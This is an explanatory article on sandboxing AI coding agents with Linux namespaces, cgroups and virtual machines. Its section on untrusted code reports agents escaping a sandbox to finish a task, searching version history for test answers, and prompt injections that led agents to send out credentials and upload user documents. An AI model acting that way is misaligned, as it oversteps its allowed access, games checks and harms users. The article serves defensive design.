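# Running untrusted AI agent code in Linux containers: namespaces, cgroups and the risk of a shared kernel

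## Agent code, containers and the Linux kernel

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the machine and a limited share of its resources. Programs inside it see their own files, processes and network addresses, much as they would on a separate computer, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and serves every program. Docker, a tool released in 2013, made containers a common way to package and run server software, and much of that software came from the people who ran the machine or from suppliers they had chosen. AI agents make it less safe to assume that the code in a container comes from a trusted source. An agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model selects. For a coding agent, those actions are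 mostly running commands and programs, many of them written seconds earlier.

### The kernel and the programs it serves

A processor runs code in at least two modes. Code in kernel mode can use every instruction, access all of memory and control every device. Code in user mode can compute and use the memory the kernel has assigned to it, but the hardware stops it from directly accessing the disk, the network card or another program's memory. On Linux, the kernel runs in kernel mode and everything else, from a text editor to a database, runs in user mode.

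A process is a running program together with its memory, its open files and the user identity it runs under. When a process needs to do something that user mode forbids, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, for example to open a file or create a socket. The processor switches to kernel mode at a fixed entry point. The kernel then checks whether the process is allowed to do what it requested, carries it out if so, and switches back to user mode. Linux has more than three hundred system calls, and some of them run large, rarely used parts of the kernel. A bug in that code can let an unprivileged process make the kernel use its full privilege to do something it should have refused.

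A process that runs as root, the Linux administrator account, passes most permission checks. Linux divides root's privileges into about forty capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading new code into the kernel. An operator can therefore start a process as root inside a container but withhold most of those privileges. Whatever capabilities it has, the process still runs in user mode and has to go through system calls. Someone who exploits a kernel flaw doesn't need root's permissions, because the flaw is in the kernel, which enforces those permissions.

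The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives publicly disclosed flaws numbers made up of a year and a serial number. CVE-2024-21626, for instance, is a flaw in runc, the program that sets up containers for Docker and many other systems. A reference to a directory on the host (the machine running the containers) leaked into the container, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's files. The maintainers have patched the flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites it as an example of the weaknesses that agent products inherit when they build on ordinary container tools. A CVE number only identifies a flaw. Severity is scored separately, and an operator can't tell from either whether a particular machine has the fix.

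### One kernel for all, or one each

A virtual machine is a computer made in software, and it boots its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses special processor features to keep each one in its own region of memory. Containers don't need a hypervisor, and they share the host's kernel. They start about as fast as any other process because they have no kernel to boot, but a Linux container can't run Windows or a different version of the Linux kernel.

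The difference shows in something as small as a program reading one file.

When a program in a container reads a file, it makes a system call that names the file, and the host's kernel handles the call. The kernel looks up the name in the container's own view of the filesystem, which a feature called a namespace provides. It then checks the permissions and looks in the page cache, its in-memory copy of file contents. If the contents aren't there, the kernel's disk driver fetches them. The kernel then copies the bytes into the program's memory. All the privileged code that ran belongs to the host, and so does the page cache. Red Hat, a Linux vendor, points out that in the standard setup, containers built on the same packaged files also share the cached copies of those files.

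In a virtual machine, the program makes the same system call, but the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles it with its own permission checks and page cache. If the contents are already in that cache, the read normally ends there without any work by the host's kernel. If they aren't, the guest kernel sends a request to a virtual disk, the processor leaves the guest, and a program on the host makes its own system call to read the matching blocks from a disk image. The host's kernel does some work in this case, but the untrusted program never calls it directly.

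An attacker who uses a flaw to take control of the kernel from inside a container controls the host and every other container on it. If the attacker uses the same kind of flaw inside a virtual machine, they control only that machine's own kernel and still have to get through the hypervisor to reach the host.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works through a task. A program called the harness sends the user's request to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is often a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds its output to the text so far, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin notes that one request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

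Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program read spreadsheets. The agent installs a package from a public registry, and the package's installation script runs. The agent then writes a function and runs the tests, which fail because the current version of the package has renamed something. It reads the error, rewrites the function and runs the tests again. By then the machine has executed a stranger's installation script, any other code that came with the package, and two versions of a new function, and quite possibly no person has read any of this code.

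The loop and the code it runs can be in different places. OpenAI's *Architecture* separates the harness from the environment, where commands run, and the environment can be a remote sandbox, a laptop or a Docker container. Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. According to its May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, the whole loop first ran inside a virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop out and left code execution inside, and judges that this reduced security only a little. The risk of escape depends on the boundary around the environment.

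### Why the code counts as untrusted

Security engineers treat code as untrusted when they can't rule out that it will do harm, regardless of who wrote it or what they intended. Agent code meets this definition for several reasons.

The simplest risk is error. A model can misread a request and delete or change the wrong thing. Even in a competent run, an agent can do things nobody requested. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. A model can also pursue the right goal by means that nobody allowed. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Better models don't necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic says they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions,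 including ways that nobody thought to block.

Attackers can also plant instructions in the web pages, documentation and error messages that a model reads, a technique known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives this as a reason for keeping internet access off by default while the company's cloud agent works. Training reduces the risk a good deal but doesn't eliminate it. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, Anthropic puts the success rate of such attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred attempts that adapt to the model's responses. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

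In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat them as suspect. Asking a person to approve each action is also a weak safeguard, since by Anthropic's count users approved about 93% of requests.

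### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can already do and what the defence has to prevent. An attacker targeting an ordinary web server starts outside and needs a flaw to run code on it, so the container is a second line of defence. An agent's operator deliberately provides a place to run newly written code, so the attacker doesn't need that first flaw. Red Hat describes the needs of a coding agent (shell commands, files, network calls) as "the same capability profile as a compromised workload". It seems right to assume that hostile code is running inside the container from the start, that it can make any system call the container permits, and that it can try again after a failure. The defence therefore has to stop that code from getting out of the container.

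That question leaves out much of what can go wrong with an agent. In one case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file led Cowork to upload a user's documents to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own service, which the network rules allowed. This happened without a breach of the virtual machine. Red Hat tested both problems with one agent in three setups. A virtual machine alone contained an attack on the kernel but let data out over the network. A policy layer on a shared kernel, which restricted files and network traffic, stopped the data leak but not the kernel attack. The two together stopped both. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product and chose one attack to suit each defence, so the test can't rank them. It does illustrate that a separate kernel and a network policy protect against different attacks, and that neither can replace the other.

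### What agent products use now

On a developer's computer, the usual boundary is an operating-system sandbox. On Linux, the sandbox applies the kernel features that containers use to individual commands, without packaging a whole container. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Codex confines commands on Linux with bubblewrap, a small tool that sets up namespaces, and seccomp, a kernel filter that allows or refuses a process's system calls. By default, the commands have no network access and can write only to the active workspace. OpenAI's *Sandbox* adds that package managers and test runners inherit the same limits. The code editor Zed also uses bubblewrap for its agent's terminal commands.

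Cursor, another code editor with an agent, pairs seccomp with Landlock, a kernel component that restricts access to files. As of July 2026, Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a mode in which shell commands that aren't pre-approved run in this sandbox if they can work within its limits. A classifier reviews those that can't, but Cursor warns that this review is not a security boundary.

Claude Code has the same kind of sandbox, but it is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, commands run outside it if a required component is missing, unless the user has changed another setting. It covers only shell commands, not the agent's built-in file tools. On Linux, sandboxed commands in all of these products still make system calls to the same kernel that runs the developer's browser and controls access to their other files.

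Hosted services vary more. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product goes into gVisor, a user-space kernel that answers most of the code's system calls itself, so few reach the host. Cowork uses a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and so, by Anthropic's description, do Claude Code's cloud sessions. Anthropic says it isolates Cowork differently from the local version of Claude Code because office workers, unlike developers, often can't judge whether a command looks dangerous, and so need a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. Docker now offers Docker Sandboxes, which puts an agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with very few emulated devices. Docker runs Cursor's agent there without approval prompts by default. Cursor's own cloud agents each get a dedicated machine, which Cursor doesn't describe further.

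OpenAI is less specific about its hosted products. Codex's cloud version runs in "isolated OpenAI-managed containers", and the sandboxes that OpenAI rents to developers come in container sizes, with outbound network access on unless the developer restricts it. Neither description names the isolation technology, and the same container image can run directly on a host's kernel, on gVisor, or inside a virtual machine, as it does in Red Hat's product. For developers who supply their own environment, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated compute "such as virtual machines". None of these makers plainly documents an ordinary container on a shared kernel as the default for hosted agent code, though OpenAI's wording is compatible with one.

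Engineers disagree about how strong the boundary around agent code has to be. Some think a container on a shared kernel is enough if the operator strips its privileges, filters its system calls and installs kernel fixes promptly. Others think the code needs its own kernel, because one flaw in a shared kernel can undo every restriction that kernel enforces. Some would plan for escape from any boundary, including a virtual machine, and set up credentials, networks and monitoring so that escaped code can do little.

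## Namespaces: what a contained process can see

A program refers to most things outside its own memory by name, such as a path for a file, a number for a process or a port for a network service. A namespace determines what those names refer to for a particular group of processes. *namespaces(7)*, a page in the standard Linux programmers' manual, describes it as a wrapper around a global resource that makes it appear to the processes inside that they have their own copy. Two containers can each have a file at /etc/passwd, a process numbered 1 and a server on port 8080, because the kernel looks up each container's names separately. A process generally can't open, signal or connect to something it has no name for.

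A container runtime such as runc creates a container by combining most of Linux's eight types of namespace with other restrictions. The kernel has no single object called a container. Ordinary host processes are also in namespaces, the initial ones that the kernel creates when it boots.

### The eight types

Kernel developers added the types over eighteen years.

| Namespace | In the kernel since | What it separates | What a process would have without it |
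|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 2.4.19 (2002) | The list of mounted filesystems, and so the directory tree | The host's directory tree |
| UTS | 2.6.19 (2006) | The hostname and an older kind of network domain name | The host's name, which a privileged process could change for everyone |
| IPC | 2.6.19 (2006) | Message queues and one older family of shared memory | Sight of other programs' queues and shared memory |
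| PID | 2.6.24 (2008) | Process IDs | Sight of every process on the machine |
| Network | Largely complete in 2.6.29 (2009) | Network devices, addresses, routes, firewall rules and ports | The host's network connections, including services meant only for local use |
| User | Complete in 3.8 (2013) | User and group IDs, capabilities and stored keys | The same user ID inside and outside, so that root inside is root on the host |
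| Cgroup | 4.6 (2016) | The visible starting point of the cgroup tree | The full path of its cgroup on the host |
| Time | 5.6 (2020) | Two clocks that measure elapsed time | The host's uptime |

Mounting attaches a filesystem to a place in the directory tree. According to the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new mount namespace begins with a copy of its creator's list of mounts. A process in it can therefore read the same files as before. To hide them, the runtime has to replace the inherited tree with the container's own files.

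By default, later changes to the list stay inside the namespace. Developers found this too strict in some cases, because users had to mount a newly inserted optical disc in every namespace, so Linux 2.6.15 added a way for mounts to propagate between namespaces. Systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, now turns propagation on everywhere, and a tool that needs isolation has to turn it off. If the new mount namespace belongs to a different user namespace, the kernel keeps mounts made inside it from appearing on the host, though mounts made on the host can still appear inside. The kernel also locks the inherited mounts in this case. If an administrator has covered a password file with an empty one or made a directory read-only, someone who then creates their own user and mount namespaces can't remove the cover or make the directory writable, even as root inside them.

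PID namespaces form a tree, and a process has one ID in its own namespace and another in each namespace above it. The Linux man page *pid_namespaces(7)* says that one process can "see" another if it can use the other's ID in system calls, for example to send it a signal. Host processes can see the processes in a container in this sense, but a contained process can't see those on the host.

The first process in a PID namespace gets ID 1. If it ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace. Agents often leave test servers and background jobs running, and an operator can stop all of them by killing process 1 from the host.

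Programs such as ps list processes by reading /proc, a directory whose contents the kernel generates on request. Each mounted copy of /proc shows the processes visible to the process that mounted it, so a runtime that creates a new PID namespace also has to mount a fresh copy. With the old copy, a contained process could still list and read about the host's processes, although it couldn't signal them.

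A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, which lets programs on one machine connect to each other and is switched off at first. A sandbox can cut a command off from the network by starting it in a new network namespace and adding no devices. To connect a container, the runtime normally creates a pair of virtual network devices that work like the two ends of a cable. One end goes into the container and the other stays on the host, whose kernel forwards the traffic and can filter it.

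Local sockets, which programs on one machine use to exchange data, are easy to overlook. A network namespace isolates one kind, abstract sockets, according to the Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*. Other local sockets have a path in the filesystem, so whether a process can find them depends on its mounts. If an operator mounts the Docker service's control socket in a container, code in that container can send commands to Docker even without network access.

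A cgroup namespace changes only the cgroup paths that a process sees, while the cgroups set the resource limits. In an example from the Linux man-pages' *cgroup_namespaces(7)*, a process in the group "/sub" enters a new cgroup namespace and then sees its own group as "/" and a neighbouring group as "/../sub2". Hiding the host's paths avoids leaking details of the container system and makes it easier to move a container to another machine. With suitable mounts, the namespace also stops a process from changing the settings of a parent group whose files belong to the same user ID.

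The time namespace does the least for security, and many containers don't have one. It adds an offset to the clock that measures elapsed time and to a similar clock that also counts time spent suspended. In an example from the Linux manual page *time_namespaces(7)*, a machine that has been up for 21 hours appears from inside the namespace to have been up for a week and 21 hours. The time namespace was designed to keep these clocks consistent when a running container moves to another host. Containers still share the host's date and time of day, because giving each namespace its own would have made the kernel slower and more complicated.

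### How processes enter namespaces

Processes enter namespaces mainly through three system calls. Clone creates a new process and can put it in new namespaces. Unshare moves the calling process into new namespaces, and setns moves it into an existing one. PID and time namespaces are exceptions. A process keeps its own PID namespace for life, because many programs would break if their process ID changed. Unshare and setns therefore affect only the PID namespace of its future children. A process can place its children further down the PID namespace tree but never further up.

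Agent systems use setns frequently. A harness often keeps one container open for a whole task. Each time the model chooses a command, the runtime starts a process on the host, and that process joins the container's namespaces before it runs the command.

To join a namespace, a process needs a handle to it, which it gets by opening a file under /proc. Each process has a directory there with an entry for each of its namespaces, and each entry contains an identifying number. Two processes share a namespace if their entries for it have the same number. An administrator can therefore check whether a container has its own network namespace or is using the host's. A namespace normally disappears when its last process leaves, but it remains as long as a handle to it is open.

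The kernel's record of each process points to a small structure called nsproxy, which points to the process's mount, UTS, IPC, network, cgroup and time namespaces. Processes that share all of these namespaces share one nsproxy, and the kernel makes a new one when a process changes any of them. The kernel keeps the PID namespace with the process's ID numbers, and the user namespace with its credentials, which record its user ID and capabilities.

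When a program requests the hostname, the kernel follows pointers from the calling process to its UTS namespace and returns the name stored there. The same code handles requests from host and contained programs, and only the pointers differ. The separation therefore depends on every relevant kernel function using the caller's namespaces. If one used the initial namespace by mistake, the separation would fail for whatever that function controls.

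### User IDs inside and outside

The user namespace translates identities. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, each line of its map consists of three numbers: the first ID inside, the first ID outside and the length of the range. Take a container whose map is 0, 100000, 65536. For any ID *u* from 0 to 65535,

outside ID = 100000 + *u*.

Root has ID 0 inside the container and ID 100000 on the host. An ordinary user with ID 1000 inside has ID 101000 on the host. ID 70000 doesn't exist in this container, and a process that tries to switch to it gets an error. A second container could have a range that starts at 165536, so the two containers' roots would be different users on the host.

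Before checking permissions on a file, the kernel converts the IDs of both the process and the file to their values in the initial user namespace. Suppose a file owned by the host's root and readable only by its owner ends up in the container by mistake. The container's root is user 100000 there and the file's owner is user 0, so the kernel refuses access. Root's usual power to override file permissions doesn't help, because it applies only to files whose user and group IDs are both in the container's ID map.

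IDs that are not in the map appear inside the namespace as 65534, which Linux systems usually label "nobody". Kerrisk's training slides, *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces* (2023), show this with a process that belongs to user 1000. Just after it enters a new user namespace, before anyone has written a map, the process sees its own ID as 65534 but has every capability in that namespace.

An unprivileged user can create a user namespace but can map only one ID into it, their own. Mapping a range of IDs requires privilege in the parent namespace. Tools that run containers without root usually get the range from a privileged helper, which checks a list of ranges that the administrator has assigned to each user. The kernel accepts a map only once, so nobody can change it later.

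Many containers have no user namespace of their own. Docker doesn't create one by default. A process running as root in such a container is also user 0 on the host, and only other restrictions, such as missing capabilities, prevent it from using the host's root privileges.

### Capabilities that stop at the edge

A process that creates a user namespace with unshare gets every capability inside it and loses all those it had in its previous user namespace, even if the process is run by the host's root. The kernel can grant every capability because ownership limits where they apply. Each namespace of the other seven types permanently belongs to the user namespace its creator was in at the time. To perform a privileged operation on a resource that a namespace isolates, a process needs the right capability in the user namespace that owns that namespace.

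The Linux man-pages illustrate the rule with a change of hostname. When a process tries to change the hostname, the kernel finds the user namespace that owns the process's UTS namespace and checks whether the process has the required capability there. If the runtime created both namespaces for the container, the container's root user passes the check and changes only the container's hostname. If the container still has its own user namespace but shares the host's UTS namespace, the kernel refuses the change, because the host's UTS namespace belongs to the initial user namespace, where the container's root user has no capabilities.

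A process that has a capability in a user namespace also has it in every namespace nested inside that one, so a fully privileged root process on the host can administer every container.

Some operations, such as setting the calendar clock, loading a kernel module or creating a device, affect things that no namespace separates. The kernel requires the relevant capability in the initial user namespace for these, so the contained root can appear to have every capability and still fail at all of them. It also can't mount a disk's filesystem, though it may mount some types that the kernel itself provides, such as a temporary filesystem in memory. Since Linux 3.8, any user has been able to create a user namespace and perform operations such as the permitted mounts, which lets unprivileged programs run kernel code that only administrators could run before.

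The change also let users get around some file permissions. Linux can exclude particular people from a file by giving members of a group less access than everyone else, which worked because an ordinary user couldn't leave a group. Once any user could become root in a namespace of their own, they could drop the group there and gain access to the file. Linux 3.19 fixed this by requiring an unprivileged user to disable changes to group membership in the namespace before mapping a group ID. It's hard to be sure that developers have found every other old rule that relied on ordinary users lacking such privileges.

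### From "run this image" to the agent's shell

Suppose a service tells a runtime to run an image and start a shell in it for a coding agent, with a user namespace and the ID map above. The runtime takes roughly the following steps, though the details and exact order vary between runtimes.

An image is a stack of packaged directories with a description of how to start the program. Software on the host unpacks the directories and combines them into one tree, with the image's files in read-only layers and an empty writable layer on top. The files have to appear to belong to the container's users, so the runtime can either change their owners on disk to IDs from 100000 upwards or have the kernel translate their ownership when it mounts them. These steps all take place in ordinary host directories.

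The runtime then starts a child process in a new user namespace, and the child waits while its parent writes the ID map. The example program in Linux man-pages includes the same pause. If the child started a new program before it had a mapped ID of 0, it would lose the capabilities it needs for the rest of the setup.

Once the map is in place, the child creates the mount, UTS, IPC, network, PID and cgroup namespaces. The new user namespace owns them all because the child is already in it. A process can't change its own PID namespace, so the child starts another process, which becomes process 1 in the container. Meanwhile, the parent puts the new processes in the cgroup that will limit their resources, and software on the host connects the virtual network cable.

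Process 1 still sees a copy of the host's directory tree. It attaches the image's tree, a fresh /proc, a small set of harmless devices and the agent's project directory. It then makes the new tree its root directory and detaches the old one. From then on, it can reach host files by path only in directories the operator chose to mount, here the project directory. It sets the hostname, gives up most of its capabilities and applies the remaining restrictions, including its system call filter.

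In the last step, the runtime makes a system call that replaces its own program in process 1 with the shell. The process keeps its namespaces and restrictions, so the shell is confined from its first instruction.

The process can also inherit files that the runtime left open. In CVE-2024-21626, runc leaked a reference to a host directory into the container this way. Namespaces control how the kernel looks up names, but a process can use a file or directory that is already open without another lookup. The runtime therefore has to close everything the container shouldn't have before it runs the container's code.

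The table shows how the finished process might look, with invented names and numbers.

| | From inside the container | From the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process ID | 1 | 48213 |
| User ID | 0 (root) | 100000 |
| Root directory | / | A directory in the runtime's storage area |
| Visible processes | The shell and whatever it starts | Every process on the machine, including these |
| Hostname | agent-7 | build-host-3 |
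| Network | One device with a private address | The other end of the virtual cable, among the host's own devices |
| Cgroup path | / | A long path that includes the container's ID |
| Kernel version | The host's | The host's |

In a session recorded in Linux man-pages, user 1000 starts a shell in new user, mount and PID namespaces. Inside those namespaces, the shell is process 1 and runs as root with a full set of capabilities. After the user mounts a new /proc, a command that lists all processes shows only the shell and itself.

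### What no namespace separates

Namespaces don't isolate the kernel's own code and memory, which all containers on a host share. That memory holds the page cache and the records that make up the namespaces, including the pointers and the ID maps.

Kernel modules are pieces of code, such as drivers and network protocols, that can be added to the kernel while the system is running. A contained process can't load a module directly, but the kernel loads some automatically when a program first asks for a feature they provide. An ordinary request from inside a container can therefore sometimes add code to the kernel that all the containers share.

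The kernel has hundreds of adjustable settings, most of them visible as files under /proc/sys. Some, such as the hostname, many network options and the limits on message queues, have a separate value in each namespace. Many others have one value for the whole machine, including those that control whether programs can reserve more memory than the machine has and whether the kernel restarts after a serious internal error. Docker normally makes the files under /proc/sys read-only inside a container. The operator can't make a machine-wide setting stricter for an agent's container alone, because the change applies to everything on the host.

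The kernel's message log has no namespace. An engineer at Huawei proposed one, but the mainline kernel never adopted it. Physical hardware is shared too, and a contained process that reads the usual files under /proc will often see all of the host's processors and memory, even if it is allowed to use only a small part of them. A program that reads those files to decide how much memory to use can plan for 256 gigabytes in a container limited to two.

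## Cgroups: what a contained process can use

The kernel uses control groups, or cgroups, to count and limit the resources a group of processes uses. Namespaces don't limit resource use, so without cgroups, a process with its own namespace of each of the eight types could still fill the machine's memory, keep every processor busy, or start processes until the kernel can't create any more.

### The tree and its controllers

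The kernel presents cgroups as a tree of directories. Making a directory creates a group, and the files inside show the group's settings and current resource use. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the current version, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its parent's group. A process can't leave its group by changing its user ID or by outliving its parent. Only a process with write access to the right control files can move it, and runtimes normally hide those files from the container or make them read-only.

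A controller is the part of the kernel that manages one kind of resource for these groups. Four controllers matter most for agent code.

| Controller | What it limits | What the kernel does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Processor time in each short period | Pauses the group until the next period |
| Memory | Memory in use, with a soft limit and a hard one | At the soft limit, slows the group and frees memory; at the hard limit, kills if it can't free enough |
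| Process count | Processes and threads that exist at once | Refuses to create another |
| Disk I/O | Bytes or operations per second on each device | Delays further reads and writes |

A group's limit also covers the groups below it. Suppose an operator gives one group 64 GiB for all agent work and places a hundred sessions under it, each with a limit of 1 GiB. The kernel accepts this even though the session limits add up to 100 GiB, which is useful because most sessions stay far below their limit. A session can divide its 1 GiB among subgroups but can't increase it. If the sessions together reach 64 GiB, however, the kernel may kill a process in a session that is well within its own limit.

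Each of these limits defaults to "max", meaning no limit, so a container can have a cgroup and still use the whole machine.

### From version 1 to version 2

The first version of cgroups, released in Linux 2.6.24 in January 2008, allowed many separate trees of groups. A process could be in one group for memory and in an unrelated group for disk I/O. In practice, most administrators gave each controller its own tree and had to maintain several similar trees. The controllers also couldn't work together. When a program writes a file, the data usually goes into the page cache first, and the kernel writes it to disk later. To charge that write to the right group, the kernel has to connect the memory group with the disk I/O group, but in version 1 the two could be unrelated.

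Version 2 of cgroups arrived in Linux 4.5 in 2016 with a single tree for all controllers. It can attribute delayed writes to the right group, though only on some filesystems, including ext4 and XFS. In version 1, the kernel started a helper program whenever a group became empty. Version 2 replaced this with a status file that a monitoring program can watch. Both versions can be active on one machine, with each controller assigned to one or the other.

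### How the kernel enforces a limit

The kernel usually supplies memory when a process first touches it, not when the process reserves it. It does this in pages, typically of 4 KiB, and charges each page to the process's group. It also charges the group for cached file contents. When a charge would take the group over its hard limit, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory. It can discard cached file contents, since it can read them again from disk, and move other pages to swap space if the group has any. If this fails, it runs the out-of-memory killer, which kills a process chosen only from that group.

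When a group exceeds its soft limit, the kernel slows the group's processes and makes them free memory. A program outside the group can then notice and either grant more memory or stop the job. Exceeding the soft limit never triggers the out-of-memory killer. Heo recommends the soft limit as the main control and reserves the hard limit for faulty or malicious software.

For CPU time, the group gets a quota *Q* in each period *P*, which is 100 milliseconds by default. A quota equal to the period amounts to one full processor. If *n* threads are busy at the same time on *n* free processors, then in each period they can run for about

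*Q* / *n*

before the kernel pauses them all until the next period begins.

It matters that the kernel does this counting itself. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent sandbox that works without cgroups. A supervisor process intercepts the system calls that request memory or create processes and keeps its own totals. It limits CPU use by repeatedly pausing and resuming the program. The memory count misses some growth, such as that of a program's main stack. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for buggy code that isn't hostile, but concede that cgroups are stronger against code that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

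### One session with four limits

In this example, an agent session can use up to 1 GiB of memory, one CPU and 100 processes, and has a ten-minute deadline. The host has at least eight processors. The figures for the programs below are invented.

The agent starts a build that runs eight compilers in parallel. The shell and the build tool use 64 MiB, and each compiler will eventually need 200 MiB, for a total of 1,664 MiB. The eight compilers use up the CPU quota in about 12.5 milliseconds of every 100, and the group then waits for the other 87.5, so the build is slow but still makes progress. When each compiler has grown to about 120 MiB, the group reaches its 1,024 MiB memory limit. The kernel discards what cached files it can, but this doesn't free enough memory, so it kills a process, most likely one of the compilers. The build tool then reports a failure.

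The agent reads the error and tries again with four compilers, which need 864 MiB in total and fit within the memory limit. But a mistake in the build script makes every build trigger another one. The group never exceeds its memory, CPU or process limit, so the kernel does not stop it. No cgroup controller limits elapsed time, so the harness or the runtime has to keep a timer outside the container. After ten minutes, the session can have used at most about 600 CPU-seconds, however many programs it ran.

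In another session, the agent writes a script that starts a copy of itself, and every copy does the same, so the number of copies doubles each round. Without a limit, twenty rounds would produce more than a million. Here, the group is limited to 100 processes, including the shell. There are 64 copies after six rounds, and the group reaches its limit during the seventh. Every further attempt to start a copy returns an error. The copies can keep trying, but they share one CPU, and the rest of the host continues to work.

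Once the group reaches its process limit, the session is useless because the shell can't start even a command that lists files. The runtime can still move a process into the group from outside, since the limit applies only to creating processes, but that process can't start any others. The simplest remedy is to kill every process in the group.

### Why the whole group has to go

When a command has run too long, killing the shell that the harness started doesn't stop the shell's children. The kernel gives them a new parent and they keep running, so the endless build or the hundred copies would continue. Listing the processes and killing them one by one isn't reliable either, because a script that keeps starting processes can create new ones between the listing and the kill.

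In cgroup version 2, the harness can write to a control file to kill every process in a group and its subgroups, including any being created at that moment. Killing process 1 in the container's PID namespace has a similar effect but ends the whole container. If the harness puts each command in its own subgroup, it can kill one command and all its descendants while keeping the session open.

When a cgroup runs out of memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer may by default kill only some of its processes. It may kill a test database, for example, and leave the test runner waiting for a reply. The `memory.oom.group` setting makes the kernel kill either every process in the group or none.

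### What agents use in practice

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory and CPU time coding agents use. They ran Claude Code on software repair tasks from SWE-rebench, a public benchmark, with each task in its own container on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. They set no resource limits and sampled usage once a second. Of the 144 runs, 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU, and 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's service on a subset of the same tasks.

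The agents used little CPU time, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Memory was the scarcer resource. The agent software held steady at about 185 MB, but commands such as test runs and package installations pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB before it fell back. With Haiku, tools were running 28.5% of the time, and 98.5% of the large memory bursts came during those periods. GLM's bursts were less concentrated in tool runs. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average, while the heaviest 5% of Haiku's test commands each added 518 MB or more.

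The most extreme run peaked at 4,060 MB of memory, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Reserving the peak for that run would leave more than 90% of the memory idle on average. With 4 GB reserved for each agent, the test machine could hold 32 agents. A limit near the average would have killed the tests. Peaks ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB, so the 1 GiB limit in the example above would have been enough for some of these tasks and too low for others. A ten-minute deadline would have stopped at least some of the GLM runs, which averaged 10.8 minutes.

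Past use is a poor guide to a suitable limit. In most tasks, the agent at some point ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and memory could build up by as much as 502 MB over the repeats. The paper also reports that three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different solutions. This shows that runs can differ, but one task can't show how much they usually do. The ratio of 15.4 also needs care, because the paper compares this one worst case with typical figures of about 1 to 3 for other cloud workloads.

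Zheng and colleagues argue that killing an agent is unusually disruptive, because it destroys the model's accumulated context and a new attempt may take a different path. This is true of their setup, where the agent loop ran inside the container. If the harness runs outside, as in OpenAI's separated design and now in Claude Cowork, running out of memory kills only the command, and the model can receive the error and try a command that needs less memory.

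They also argue that monitoring programs outside the kernel are too slow because they take tens of milliseconds to respond. But the bursts in their own data lasted one or two seconds, so a monitor would often have time to act, provided some memory was kept spare. The fastest growth they saw was 3 GB per second, which would add 150 MB to a group's memory use in 50 milliseconds.

AgentCgroup proposes a controller of the same name that gives every command its own subgroup. The agent can declare in advance that a command will need a lot of memory, and small programs loaded into the kernel slow or freeze less important groups before any process has to be killed. In one test, three recorded workloads that together needed about 1,233 MB had to share 1,100 MB. Ordinary handling killed one of them, while the new controller let all three finish. The test replayed the recordings at fifty times normal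 speed on a specially patched kernel, without a live agent, so it provides little evidence about whether agents would declare their needs accurately. An operator running hostile code would still want a hard memory limit that doesn't depend on such declarations.

### Exhaustion and access

Cgroups protect the host and its other users from a program that uses too much memory, CPU time or disk bandwidth, but other mechanisms have to control most of what the program can access. For example, a program that copies a private key reads only a few kilobytes and sends them over the network. This is far below any sensible limit, and no resource controller examines what the program reads. Cgroups can control access to device files, though, because an operator can attach a small program to a cgroup to allow or refuse access to particular devices.

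Cgroups leave gaps even in protection against resource exhaustion. Heo describes memory accounting as "not completely water-tight". The kernel charges a shared page to one group, even if several use it. The disk controller limits the rate of reading and writing but not the space that files occupy, so an agent can slowly fill a disk unless the operator also sets a storage quota. Version 2 also has no controller for ordinary network bandwidth.

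### A missing check in the control interface

Writing to a control file runs kernel code, even though the file looks ordinary. In version 1, one of these files named a program that the kernel started when a group became empty. The kernel ran that program as root on the host, outside any container, so anyone who could change the file could in effect run code as the host's root.

The kernel didn't properly check who was setting `release_agent`, the program it runs when a version 1 cgroup becomes empty. Sable (2022) announced the flaw, *CVE-2022-0492*, on 4 February 2022 and credited Yiqi Sun and Kevin Wang of Huawei with the work that led to the fix. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could use the flaw to gain privileges and get past namespace isolation. The corrected kernel requires anyone setting this program to have the administrator capability in the initial user namespace. If a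 container has its own user namespace, its root user normally has no capabilities in the initial one.

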